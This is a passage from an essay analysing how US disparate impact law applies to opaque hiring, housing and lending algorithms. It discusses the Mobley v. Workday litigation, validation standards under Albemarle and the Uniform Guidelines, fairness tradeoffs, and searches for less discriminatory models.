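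In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the plaintiffs wanted to represent about 1.5 million current and former female employees of Wal-Mart, which left most decisions on pay and promotion to local managers. A majority of the Supreme Court held that the women could not sue as a single class. It reasoned that decisions by thousands of managers using their own judgement raised no common question that a court could resolve for everyone at once, and that an overall disparity under a policy of discretion did not identify a specific practice. But the majority accepted that a biased test given to every applicant would be different, because all the claims would concern the same test.

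A screening model is much more like the test than like the managers, because the same software scores everyone. The plaintiff can name it as the practice and compare its pass rates across groups. Yunsieg Kim and Eisler's optimism about algorithms seems justified here, because when an employer replaces a thousand managers' hunches with one model, its rejected applicants have something in common.

Under an exception in the 1991 Act, a plaintiff may challenge a process as a whole if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". In an official memorandum, the Act's sponsors gave the example of Alabama's former minimum height and weight for prison guards. Both were meant to measure strength, so a court could treat them as one requirement.

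Selmi thinks a model that nobody can interpret plainly falls under the exception. The plaintiff may not need the exception, since the model is one practice in the ordinary sense, just as an exam with fifty questions is one practice. It becomes useful if the employer insists that she name the input that caused the disparity, such as gaps in employment or distance from the office. She can then reply that the model's inputs work in combination and that not even its developer can separate them, so at this point the model's inscrutability helps her, or at worst does no harm.

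The exception helps less when the model is one stage in a longer process. Suppose software extracts skills from résumés, a second program ranks the candidates, and a recruiter picks from the top of the list. The stages may be separable even if each one is opaque. If the employer has kept the ranking and a record of whom the recruiter chose, an expert can measure the disparity at each stage without understanding how any of them works. A court would then probably require a plaintiff who challenged the whole process to name the stage responsible. If the employer kept only the final decisions, she has a good case for the exception because she cannot separate the stages.

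Final decisions alone may hide a disparity, though. Suppose that in the first example recruiters interview 300 of the 600 white applicants whom the model advanced and 150 of the 210 Black ones. The disparity seems to have gone, because 15% of each group gets an interview, but 790 Black applicants never reached a recruiter. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that screened out a disproportionate number of Black candidates at an earlier stage. The people whom the model rejected would still have a claim, if they could get the figures for the screening stage.

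Congress wrote the exception into Title VII but not into the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a gap that matters for the best-known AI case. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that age claims still follow the stricter pre-1991 approach, and rejected a claim by older police officers partly because they had not identified a specific practice within the city's pay plan. An older applicant therefore cannot use the exception in an age claim, even if she cannot tell which stage of the process rejected her.

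### Mobley's first two attempts

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's human-resources software, and that he was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let the plaintiff file again. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), she found that one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice, and that the complaint did not make clear which tools he was challenging or who was using them.

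On 12 July 2024 Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in his second complaint but allowed the impact claims to go ahead. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she accepted the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants as a specific practice. She inferred a disparity from the number of rejections, from rejection emails that arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his applying, and from the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data.

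That evidence was thin, but it only had to make the claim plausible. A rejection at night suggests that no person read the application, but it is not evidence of bias. The number of rejections is more interesting. The plaintiffs have since cited a Workday witness's testimony that the company's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance of an offer, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700.

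But applications aren't independent. Someone whose experience fits badly with one employer's needs probably fits badly with many others', and among millions of applicants, many will be rejected that many times in a row for ordinary reasons. Lin was right that the rejections called for an explanation, but she could not have treated them as proof.

The more novel part of her ruling concerned who could be sued. Title VII covers employers and their agents, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent because Mobley alleged that its customers had handed it a traditional part of hiring, the decision about whom to reject. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls the decision a landmark. Epstein Becker Green reports that before the hearing Lin asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly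 sold employers a service that automatically screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, one of which, Morehouse, is listed on Mobley's résumé.

Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the oldest, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable. A vendor's best argument is therefore that its software only carries out its customers' instructions. That argument is hard to make about a model that learned its own criteria, especially if the vendor cannot describe them. Opacity seems to help plaintiffs here, because it makes the tool look more like a decision-maker.

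### The age collective

Mobley next asked to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants. Under the age discrimination statute, people in a similar position can join a collective action, but each has to opt in, whereas members of an ordinary class action are usually included unless they opt out. At the first stage, the judge decides only whether the allegations justify telling people about the case.

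Lin granted preliminary certification in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), dated 16 May. She found that Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy", because he said that the same AI recommendation system had assessed everyone in the group. Evidence common to the group could then support every part of the first showing, including the disparity, the practice and the causal link between them. She reasoned that everyone's claim would depend on whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40. She relied partly on the passage in *Dukes* about a biased test.

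Workday objected that employers choose whether to switch the AI features on, and that the effects would vary from one employer to the next. Lin addressed the first objection by limiting the group to people whom the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened with a result short of a recommendation to hire. The software must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and labels the fit "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" would count as a denied recommendation. Lin left the parties to argue about "good" and "fair".

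On the second point she cited *Ellis v. Costco*, in which a judge had accepted nationwide figures on promotions even though some regions showed no gap. A single policy can do more harm in some places than others and still be unlawful overall. That is a fair answer to Workday's objection, but it doesn't solve the separate statistical problem shown in the table of two jobs. If older people tend to apply to employers who reject more applicants of every age, the pooled figures could show a gap that exists at none of those employers. The plaintiffs will need to compare applicants for the same openings.

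Lin also held that members did not have to show they were qualified or would have got the job. To get an order stopping the practice, they only had to show that they had to compete on an unequal footing and meant to apply again. A claim for damages might require more. This matters a good deal when a model is opaque, because an applicant who had to prove that she would have succeeded without it would first need to know what had counted against her.

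Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley met as a "low bar". Lin acknowledged this and said Workday could later present evidence that its system did not operate in a unified way. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, a product from a company Workday had acquired. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she deferred that argument to the later stage too.

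### The 2026 rulings

Workday then challenged the basis of the age claim, arguing that the statute lets existing employees sue over disparate impact but not job applicants. The full courts of appeals for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had both ruled that way. On 6 March 2026 Lin disagreed (HR Dive, 2026). Workday pointed to Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants, and she replied that the Supreme Court had rejected such arguments. Workday also said that a 2017 ruling for applicants in her own district was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended courts' duty to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Lin answered that the 2017 ruling had never depended on such deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's long-held view persuasive.

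The ruling drew a lot of attention, but it did not bring the plaintiffs any closer to proving anything. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums it up as "not much, carry on". The ruling is also less secure than the rest of the case. Lin's court is in the Ninth Circuit, so the contrary decisions elsewhere do not bind her, but an appeal could still overturn her reading. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, by early July she had refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately.

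In the same March order, Lin dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint contained no facts about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. An employer may have records of applicants' race, sex or age, or a close proxy, so a plaintiff may be able to count outcomes for those groups. Applicants rarely disclose an illness, and illnesses differ. A plaintiff who can't count outcomes has to suggest how the product disadvantages people like her, and its opacity does make that harder.

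Hughes's lawyers amended the complaint to allege that the tools could detect signs of ill health, such as medical leave and interrupted employment. On 22 June Lin let the claim continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the dispute was over whether the new allegations went beyond what Lin had allowed the plaintiffs to add. She decided that they did not, but she did not find that the software works as alleged.

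The judge also let the claims under California's civil rights law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday could be liable for its own conduct without the plaintiffs first showing that a customer was liable. She threw out a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add either.

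### The fight over who was scored

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and that the AI therefore learns to favor applicants who resemble current employees. Workday denies this, saying that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

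The court had already extended the deadline to 16 January at both sides' request. A week before that date, the plaintiffs asked for six more months, blaming late and incomplete disclosure by Workday. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) criticised their lawyers' approach, and according to Law360, Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

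Workday answered on 10 November with two filings. One opposed the classes (docket no. 449), and the other asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined (docket no. 450). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments, which are not findings.

Workday first argues that there is no single practice. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each of its more than 11,500 customers decides which to switch on and how to configure them. If that is right, the name "Workday's AI" may not refer to a single practice.

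This is a serious objection to one huge class, but a weaker one to separate groups for each feature. The exception for inseparable processes would not obviously justify a single class either. It doesn't apply to the age claim, and a vendor that can look up the label one feature gave an applicant has records that separate the stages.

Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. An applicant can't tell whether a rejection came from Spotlight or from a recruiter. But Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, could identify an individual's Skills Match result. Obtaining those records would therefore fill the gap in the evidence, and no one would need to understand the models to do it.

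Workday's most damaging assertion is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. An impact claim needs little more at the outset than each person's group and result, and if Workday is right, the plaintiffs don't know who belongs to which age group. In 2025 Lin had expected that graduation years or length of experience could often stand in for age. If the plaintiffs have not been able to use those either, they have no impact ratio to show her, and a fully transparent model would not help them.

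Finally, Workday says that, in the plaintiffs' own declarations, applicants met with the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Employers make about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applicants would report rejection or silence from both groups whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would test whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants is wider where a feature is on, or grew after an employer switched it on. The plaintiffs would again need applicants' ages for that.

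Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) described them as still pending on 25 November. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could sue individually, but each would need much the same expensive statistics about the whole group to prove their own claim.

### Tenants and homeowners

In two housing cases, plaintiffs found other ways to plead a disparity without seeing the model.

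Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a publicly funded voucher that would pay much of her rent. A landlord turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and her co-plaintiffs did not know the formula, but they alleged in *Louis v. SafeRent* that the score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, although the voucher made it much more likely that the landlord would be paid. They combined this with general statistics showing that Black and Hispanic people have worse credit records on average and are more likely to use vouchers.

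In July 2023 a federal judge allowed the fair housing claim to proceed and rejected SafeRent's argument that it was not responsible because landlords made the decisions. SafeRent settled the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers unless an independent body had validated the score. The court never decided whether the score had an unlawful impact.

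In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois said the insurer's automated fraud screening subjected their claims to more suspicion and delay. They knew even less about the model than Louis did, so they relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black customers reported more paperwork and longer waits than white customers. In September 2023 the judge accepted the use of the screening tools as the policy under challenge and let one of the fair housing claims proceed but dismissed others. The survey made the legal claim plausible, but it measured only how customers were treated, so it could not separate the software's effect from that of the staff who handled the claims. The plaintiffs would need State Farm's records to do that.

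Courts have thus let plaintiffs past the first stage of a lawsuit with evidence of repeated rejections, partial knowledge of the inputs, or a customer survey. These are substitutes for the selection rates, and none would likely satisfy a judge at trial. The fair housing plaintiffs must also show the firm causal link that the Supreme Court required in *Inclusive Communities*, a test that the Justice Department wants courts to apply more strictly.

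No American court appears yet to have decided on the merits whether an opaque model had an unlawful disparate impact. The nearest thing to a trial on the question involved a much simpler product, CoreLogic's CrimSAFE, which searched applicants' criminal records for types of offence that the landlord had chosen in advance. In 2023 a federal judge in Connecticut ruled for CoreLogic on the fair housing claims, largely because the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision. CrimSAFE is similar to Lin's spreadsheet, and the ruling leaves open how a court would treat software that derives its own criteria.

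## Business necessity when nobody can say why the model works

Once a plaintiff proves a disparity, the employer must convince the court that its model is job related and consistent with business necessity. Congress defined neither phrase in the 1991 Act, saying only that it meant the concepts in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Judges therefore still work largely from cases about written tests.

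### What *Albemarle* required

The most detailed of those cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A North Carolina paper mill had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. After that, Black workers could transfer into them if they passed two general intelligence tests, and few did. The company took the pass mark for one test from a national norm without checking whether the score was related to the work. Some white employees already in high-ranking jobs could not pass.

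Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant. He designed a study, which plant officials carried out, comparing employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. Despite several significant correlations, the Court found four faults:

- The results were patchy, and nobody had analysed what skills the jobs needed. The company therefore had no basis for assuming that a test that worked for one job would work for another.
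- The supervisors had only a vague instruction to pick out whoever "did a better job", so no one could tell what their rankings measured.
- The study mostly covered people near the top of the promotion ladder, while the company used the tests to choose people for the bottom.
- Of the 105 employees in the study, 101 were white, and all were experienced. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

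All four of the Court's objections in *Albemarle* concern the evidence that the tests predicted performance. The Court did not ask why someone who did well on a verbal test should be better at running a paper machine. It did object that the supervisors' rankings, which the company used to measure success, were unexplained. An employer with an opaque model may have a clear measure of success, such as sales or attendance, and *Albemarle* does not settle whether that is enough to justify using the model.

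Later courts have disagreed about how strict the defence is. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted a rule against hiring methadone users because it served safety and efficiency, even if those goals did not strictly require it. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia was stricter in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), holding that the cut-off on a running test for transit police had to reflect the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), the same court said that a ban on hiring drivers with certain convictions had to distinguish accurately between applicants who posed an unacceptable risk and those who did not, which is close to what a predictive model is supposed to do. The transit agency won, largely because the rejected driver offered no expert evidence to rebut its experts.

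Even in age claims, where a reasonable factor other than age is a sufficient defense, the employer has to persuade the court that it relied on such a factor, which could be difficult if the employer cannot say what the factor was.

### Three kinds of validation

The 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the source of the four-fifths rule, turned this approach into technical standards. They treat any selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or a limited exception applies. An employer can validate a procedure in three ways.

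Criterion validation compares applicants' scores with some later measure of success, the criterion. A shop might check whether people who score well on its test later make fewer mistakes at the till. Content validation shows that the test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validation is for traits that no one can observe directly. The employer has to name the trait, such as patience, then show that the test measures it and that patient people do the job better.

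An employer with an opaque résumé screener can realistically use only criterion-related validation. It cannot show that the model samples the job or measures a particular trait if nobody knows what the model measures. The technical standards in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also rule out content validation for traits such as intelligence, personality and judgement, and describe construct validation as an "extensive and arduous effort".

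Criterion validation is much less demanding, because the standards for it don't require the employer to explain why a score predicts the criterion. The employer generally needs to show a correlation between the two that would occur by chance no more than one time in twenty. It can use certain criteria, including production rate, error rate, absenteeism and length of service, without a full job analysis if it shows why they matter in that job.

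The Guidelines may not last. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its rules after the Justice Department called them unlawful in a June 2026 opinion. Ogletree Deakins, an employers' law firm, reports that the EEOC plans to rescind them. Rescinding them would not overturn *Albemarle*, but it would leave employers and judges with a less detailed standard.

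### A screener that predicts who will stay

Suppose a company that runs call centres buys a model that predicts which recruits will still be there after a year. For one year the company records the scores but doesn't use them in hiring. Of 2,000 recruits, 960 have passing scores and 1,040 have failing ones. A year later, 69% of those who passed and 51% of those who failed are still there. The correlation is about 0.18, far more than chance would explain. But the model passed 50% of the white recruits and 30% of the Black recruits, an impact ratio of 0.60.

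The company's engineers then find that the model relies heavily on the length of each applicant's résumé file name, which nobody can connect to the job.

Barocas and Selbst would expect the company to win because its model predicts well, provided that the target (the outcome it predicts) is job related. They seem to be right under the Guidelines. Length of service is an accepted criterion, the company can point to the cost of replacing staff, and the correlation is highly significant. Psychologists also scored biographical questionnaires this way long before machine learning, weighting whichever answers happened to predict success.

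Kim and Eisler expect the company to have a much harder time. They argue that a defendant must explain why its model needs its particular features and weights, and that a company that cannot interpret its model "will struggle to carry that burden". They add that the law therefore gives companies a reason to build models people can understand. But for this heavier burden they cite two articles classifying kinds of opacity, not court decisions. And if an employer can validate a test as a whole, it is not obvious why a company should have to justify each of its model's inputs.

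Their conclusion is easier to defend if an explanation counts as evidence that the model will keep working, rather than as a separate legal requirement. If the model favoured people who had worked in call centres, a judge could see why it might work next year too. The only reason to expect the file-name pattern to continue is that it held last year. It might disappear if the company advertised on a different website, or if applicants heard about it and renamed their files. The employer bears the burden of persuasion, so such doubts count against it.

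It is also harder to justify using a model for other jobs when nobody can explain it. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court accepted that an employer could use a test for jobs outside the original study only if they did not differ significantly from the jobs studied. A company that knows what its model measures can argue that both jobs require it. The call-centre company would probably have to run another study before using its screener for sales staff. It should lose if it had relied on a vendor's accuracy figures from other employers without doing its own study.

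A large dataset does not solve these problems, because even a trivial difference in retention is statistically significant with enough recruits. The standards in the eCFR call for close review when a large study finds a weak correlation and the procedure has a large adverse impact. They also warn that trying many predictors and keeping the ones that work will exaggerate validity. Machine learning does this on a huge scale, so accuracy on the training records proves very little, and the company's trial on new recruits is much better evidence.

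On these facts the company would probably satisfy the Guidelines for this one job. It would have more trouble in a court that followed *Lanning*, because a passing score is hard to describe as a minimum qualification when 51% of the people with failing scores stayed for the year. That objection would apply equally to a model everyone understood. Opacity makes the defence more expensive and more fragile, but does not defeat it unless judges adopt something like Pauline Kim's proposal that a model must be substantively meaningful as well as statistically valid.

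### When the target is wrong

A model's developer has to choose what it predicts, and its accuracy measures only how well it predicts that. Retention is easy to measure, but a call-centre worker who stays for a year may still be rude to customers. The standards call for close review when an employer relies on a single procedure related to only one of a job's many duties.

The best-documented example of a badly chosen target is a hospital algorithm that measured patients' need by past spending on their care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. The algorithm helped choose patients for a programme of extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally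 well for both groups.

The hospital wanted to find sick patients, but the model predicted cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. So at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they trained a model to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

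This algorithm would have passed a validation study that used cost as its criterion. The researchers found the fault by comparing its scores with a different outcome, so they did not need to know how it combined its inputs. A plaintiff can do the same with a hiring model if she can get the records. The model's opacity makes little difference here because a person chose the target and can say what it was.

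### When the records are biased

A company can also choose the right target and have bad records of it. Models learn from labels, the outcomes recorded for past cases. If the label is a manager's rating and the manager underrates women, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will underrate them too. It will also do well when the company tests it against more of that manager's ratings.

Selmi discusses Amazon's attempt to build a hiring model from data on successful and unsuccessful past employees. The model overwhelmingly chose men and apparently marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club". Amazon dropped the project before using it for hiring. Selmi finds this somewhat reassuring because the company could presumably work out what had gone wrong. Amazon might not have noticed the problem so quickly if the model had relied on a less obvious feature, such as the length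 of file names.

Selmi also argues that biased hiring does not have to produce a model biased against the same group, and can even produce one that favors it. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants will hire only the exceptional ones. A model trained on how those employees performed would then rate Black applicants highly. This is a good argument if the company measures performance independently, for example by counting sales, but it fails if the same manager writes the performance reviews.

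Retention can reflect discrimination even though recording it, unlike giving a rating, requires no judgment. If supervisors give Black staff the worst shifts and they leave sooner as a result, a model that accurately predicts retention is predicting the effects of the company's own discrimination. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about the pay of state agricultural agents in North Carolina, one explanation for the racial pay gap was that agents responsible for tobacco, virtually all of whom were white, earned more. Selmi draws the lesson that an employer should not explain away a disparity with a variable that discrimination has tainted, and the same reasoning should apply to a tainted label. The evidence would be in shift rosters and exit interviews, not in the model, but if the plaintiff could see that the model relied on shift patterns, they would know where to look.

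### When accuracy differs by group

The call-centre model performed well across all 2,000 recruits. Separating them by race gives a different picture:

| | Passing score | Of whom stayed | Failing score | Of whom stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White recruits | 900 | 630 (70%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
| Black recruits | 60 | 36 (60%) | 140 | 84 (60%) |
| All recruits | 960 | 666 (69%) | 1,040 | 534 (51%) |

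The score helps predict whether white recruits will stay, but not whether Black recruits will, since 60% of Black recruits stay whatever their score. Overall, 60% of white recruits stay too, yet Black recruits fail the screening far more often. If the score worked equally well for both groups, a gap this large in its predictive power would occur by chance about one time in 90.

The Guidelines call a procedure unfair when one group characteristically scores lower and the difference does not show up in job performance, which is true of this model. They generally call for a fairness study where one is technically feasible, mainly from test developers and employers with many people in the same job. Albemarle's expert had only four Black employees to study and could not have detected the problem. A vendor with millions of applicants does not have this limitation, provided its customers keep records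 of race and retention and are willing to share them.

In this case the employer's statistics count against it, because they show that the model isn't job related for the people it disproportionately rejects. Nobody has to explain the file names to establish this.

### When a better model widens the gap

Banks and colleagues point out that a more accurate model can still increase the disparity, even when the target is right, the records are sound and the score works equally well for everyone. Much of civil rights law grew up around barriers that were both unfair and inefficient. Albemarle's diploma requirement was one such barrier. The company concluded early on that it did not improve the workforce, but kept it anyway. Removing a barrier like that could help both Black workers and the employer, but with accurate models, fairness and efficiency may conflict.

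Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 600 in Group A and 400 in Group B would stay for a year. A coin toss would pass about half of each group, for an impact ratio of about 1. A perfect model would pass exactly the people who would stay, but the ratio would be 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold.

Accuracy does not always have this effect. Selmi cites research finding that when police search people they have stopped, they find contraband more often among white people than among Black people. A model designed to make searches more productive would therefore lead officers to stop fewer Black people. Greater accuracy tends to narrow gaps that come from human misjudgement and to widen gaps that reflect a real difference in the outcome.

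Real models make mistakes, and then people have to decide which kind of equality they want. Banks and colleagues list three possibilities: similar selection rates, similar error rates, and scores that mean the same thing for each group. A model that satisfies one usually cannot satisfy another. An imperfect model applied to the same applicants shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay | 600 | 400 |
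| Would stay and pass | 450 (75%) | 300 (75%) |
| Would leave | 400 | 600 |
| Would leave but pass | 150 (37.5%) | 100 (16.7%) |
| All who pass | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| Share of those passing who stay | 75% | 75% |

A pass predicts staying equally well in both groups, and people who would stay have the same chance of passing in either group. But the selection rates differ, and people who would leave are more than twice as likely to pass by mistake if they belong to Group A.

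The company could equalise those mistakes by passing another 125 people from Group B who would leave. The impact ratio would rise to 0.875, above the four-fifths threshold. But a pass would no longer indicate the same chance of staying in each group. Of the people who passed, 75% from Group A would stay, compared with 300 of 525, or 57%, from Group B.

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict while the model still makes mistakes. Alexandra Chouldechova, whose 2017 article Banks and colleagues cite, showed that the quantities are tied together:

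share of leavers who pass = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

Here p is the share of the group who would stay, v is the share of those passing who stay, and t is the share of stayers who pass. In the table, v and t are both 0.75 for each group. The formula gives 0.375 when p is 0.6 and 0.167 when p is 0.4. If p differs between the groups, at least one of the other quantities must also differ, unless the model never passes a leaver or never passes a stayer.

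Banks and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani, which found that making a model fairer can have a negligible effect on its accuracy in practice. A company may therefore be able to reduce one disparity with little loss of accuracy, but it would still have to choose which disparity to reduce.

Banks and colleagues say that disparate impact doctrine provides little guidance on that choice. They are right about error rates, which have no settled place in the three steps, but the law uses the other two measures at different points. If selection rates are unequal, the employer must justify its model, and under the Guidelines it can argue that scores predict performance equally well for each group. The model in the table would probably survive the second step on that basis, despite its ratio of 0.67. The plaintiff would then have to offer a better alternative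 or show that Group B's lower retention came from how the company treated its staff.

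## What counts as a less discriminatory model

An employer that proves its model is job related can still lose if the plaintiff shows that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Courts want evidence that the alternative would work, which was hard to provide when the alternative was an exam nobody had taken. This is easier with models because both sides can run an alternative on the same records and compare the results.

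Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a definition that a court could use. Call the usefulness of the current model U and its disparity D. Usefulness is whatever the developer trained the model to do well, such as predicting who will repay a loan. Disparity is the gap between two groups' selection rates. A less discriminatory model then has:

- usefulness of at least U − ε
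- disparity meaningfully below D

The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest loss of usefulness that makes no practical difference to the business. Computer scientists often set it very close to zero, treating accuracy rates of 97.8989% and 97.8990% as the same. Black and colleagues would let it depend on how the organisation uses the model. They also leave open whether the law should sometimes require a model that falls outside the tolerance but greatly reduces the disparity.

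### Why there is more than one good model

For a given prediction problem, many models are usually about equally accurate but decide differently about individuals and groups. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Black and colleagues therefore argue against the common assumption that each problem has one best model and that every other model is less accurate. If that assumption were true, the definition would be of little use.

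Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. One model approves all three of those men but only one of those women. Another approves two of those men and two of those women. Both models reject everyone who would not repay, so each makes two mistakes in ten decisions and is 80% accurate.

Developers cannot choose which individuals a real model gets wrong, but chance during training affects who they are. The result depends on which records the developer happens to use, the order in which the program reads them and the random numbers it starts from. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained three common types of model thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best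 and worst versions, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. They drew only 3,000 people for each dataset, and they expect lenders with far more records would see less variation.

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the model with the smallest gap between groups among equally accurate ones. Developers also narrow the options early, when they choose the outcome to predict and the inputs to use. Black and colleagues compare the process to following one branch of a tree and never seeing the models on the others.

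The conclusion that a less discriminatory model "almost always" exists is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much less discriminatory that model would be. A very accurate model makes few mistakes, so redistributing them can't reduce discrimination much. Hiring and lending models tend to make many mistakes, which leaves more room for improvement.

### How developers search

In the simplest search, the developer removes or replaces one of the model's input features, retrains the model and compares the results. Black and colleagues cite a 2021 bulletin from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which described a feature that barely improved predictions but greatly reduced acceptances of Black borrowers. The model without that feature would be the less discriminatory alternative. Removing one feature often achieves little because others carry the same information, so a thorough search tries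 combinations. Ten features allow 1,023 combinations and thirty allow more than a billion.

A developer can also reweight the training records. In the call-centre example, 600 of 1,000 people in Group A would stay for a year, compared with 400 of 1,000 in Group B. One standard method counts each Group B stayer and each Group A leaver as 1.25 people, and everyone else as about 0.83, so that each group has the equivalent of 500 stayers and 500 leavers. The weighted records no longer show a link between group and retention, so features that reveal the group become less useful for predicting who will stay. The model may also become less accurate, because the link exists in the real records.

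A third method penalises disparity during training. Instead of minimising error alone, the program minimises

error + μ × disparity

where μ sets the size of the penalty. If μ is 0.5, the program will accept one extra percentage point of error to narrow the gap by more than two points. The developer tries several values and keeps the fairest model within the tolerance. This method often needs each person's race or sex during training, and whether that is lawful is disputed. Black and colleagues prefer a broader search that uses such data only to test finished models.

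Finally, the developer can retrain the same model many times, discard the versions that are not accurate enough and choose the one with the smallest gap. This could go on forever, so Hays and colleagues devised a rule for stopping. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is at most

1 − [(t − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With α at 5%, the limit after 200 models is about 4.1%. If the best model so far has a gap of six percentage points, no new model can reduce it by more than six. The expected gain from training one more is therefore at most about a quarter of a point. The developer stops when that is no longer worth the cost.

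In their experiments, after about 60 attempts, each extra model narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train. An employer with a similarly small model could hardly call that expense burdensome, though larger models and datasets cost much more.

Some lenders already search for less discriminatory models on a large scale. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study that drew on 35 interviews, a few interviewees described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the required performance. But the study found that firms' search methods varied widely. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type, and uses mortgage lending as its example.

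### Two practical cases

Black and colleagues give two examples of successful searches. In the first, Amanda Coston and colleagues looked for alternatives to a model that assessed criminal risk, and found some whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's and whose racial gap in selection rates was more than 10% smaller. But their method produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each decision. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, object that a rejected borrower could reapply until a more favourable model came up.

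The second example involved Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning and information about borrowers' education to assess loan applications. After civil rights groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed in 2020 to let an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine its model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* draws only on the public reports, though two of its five authors had advised one of those groups during the process.

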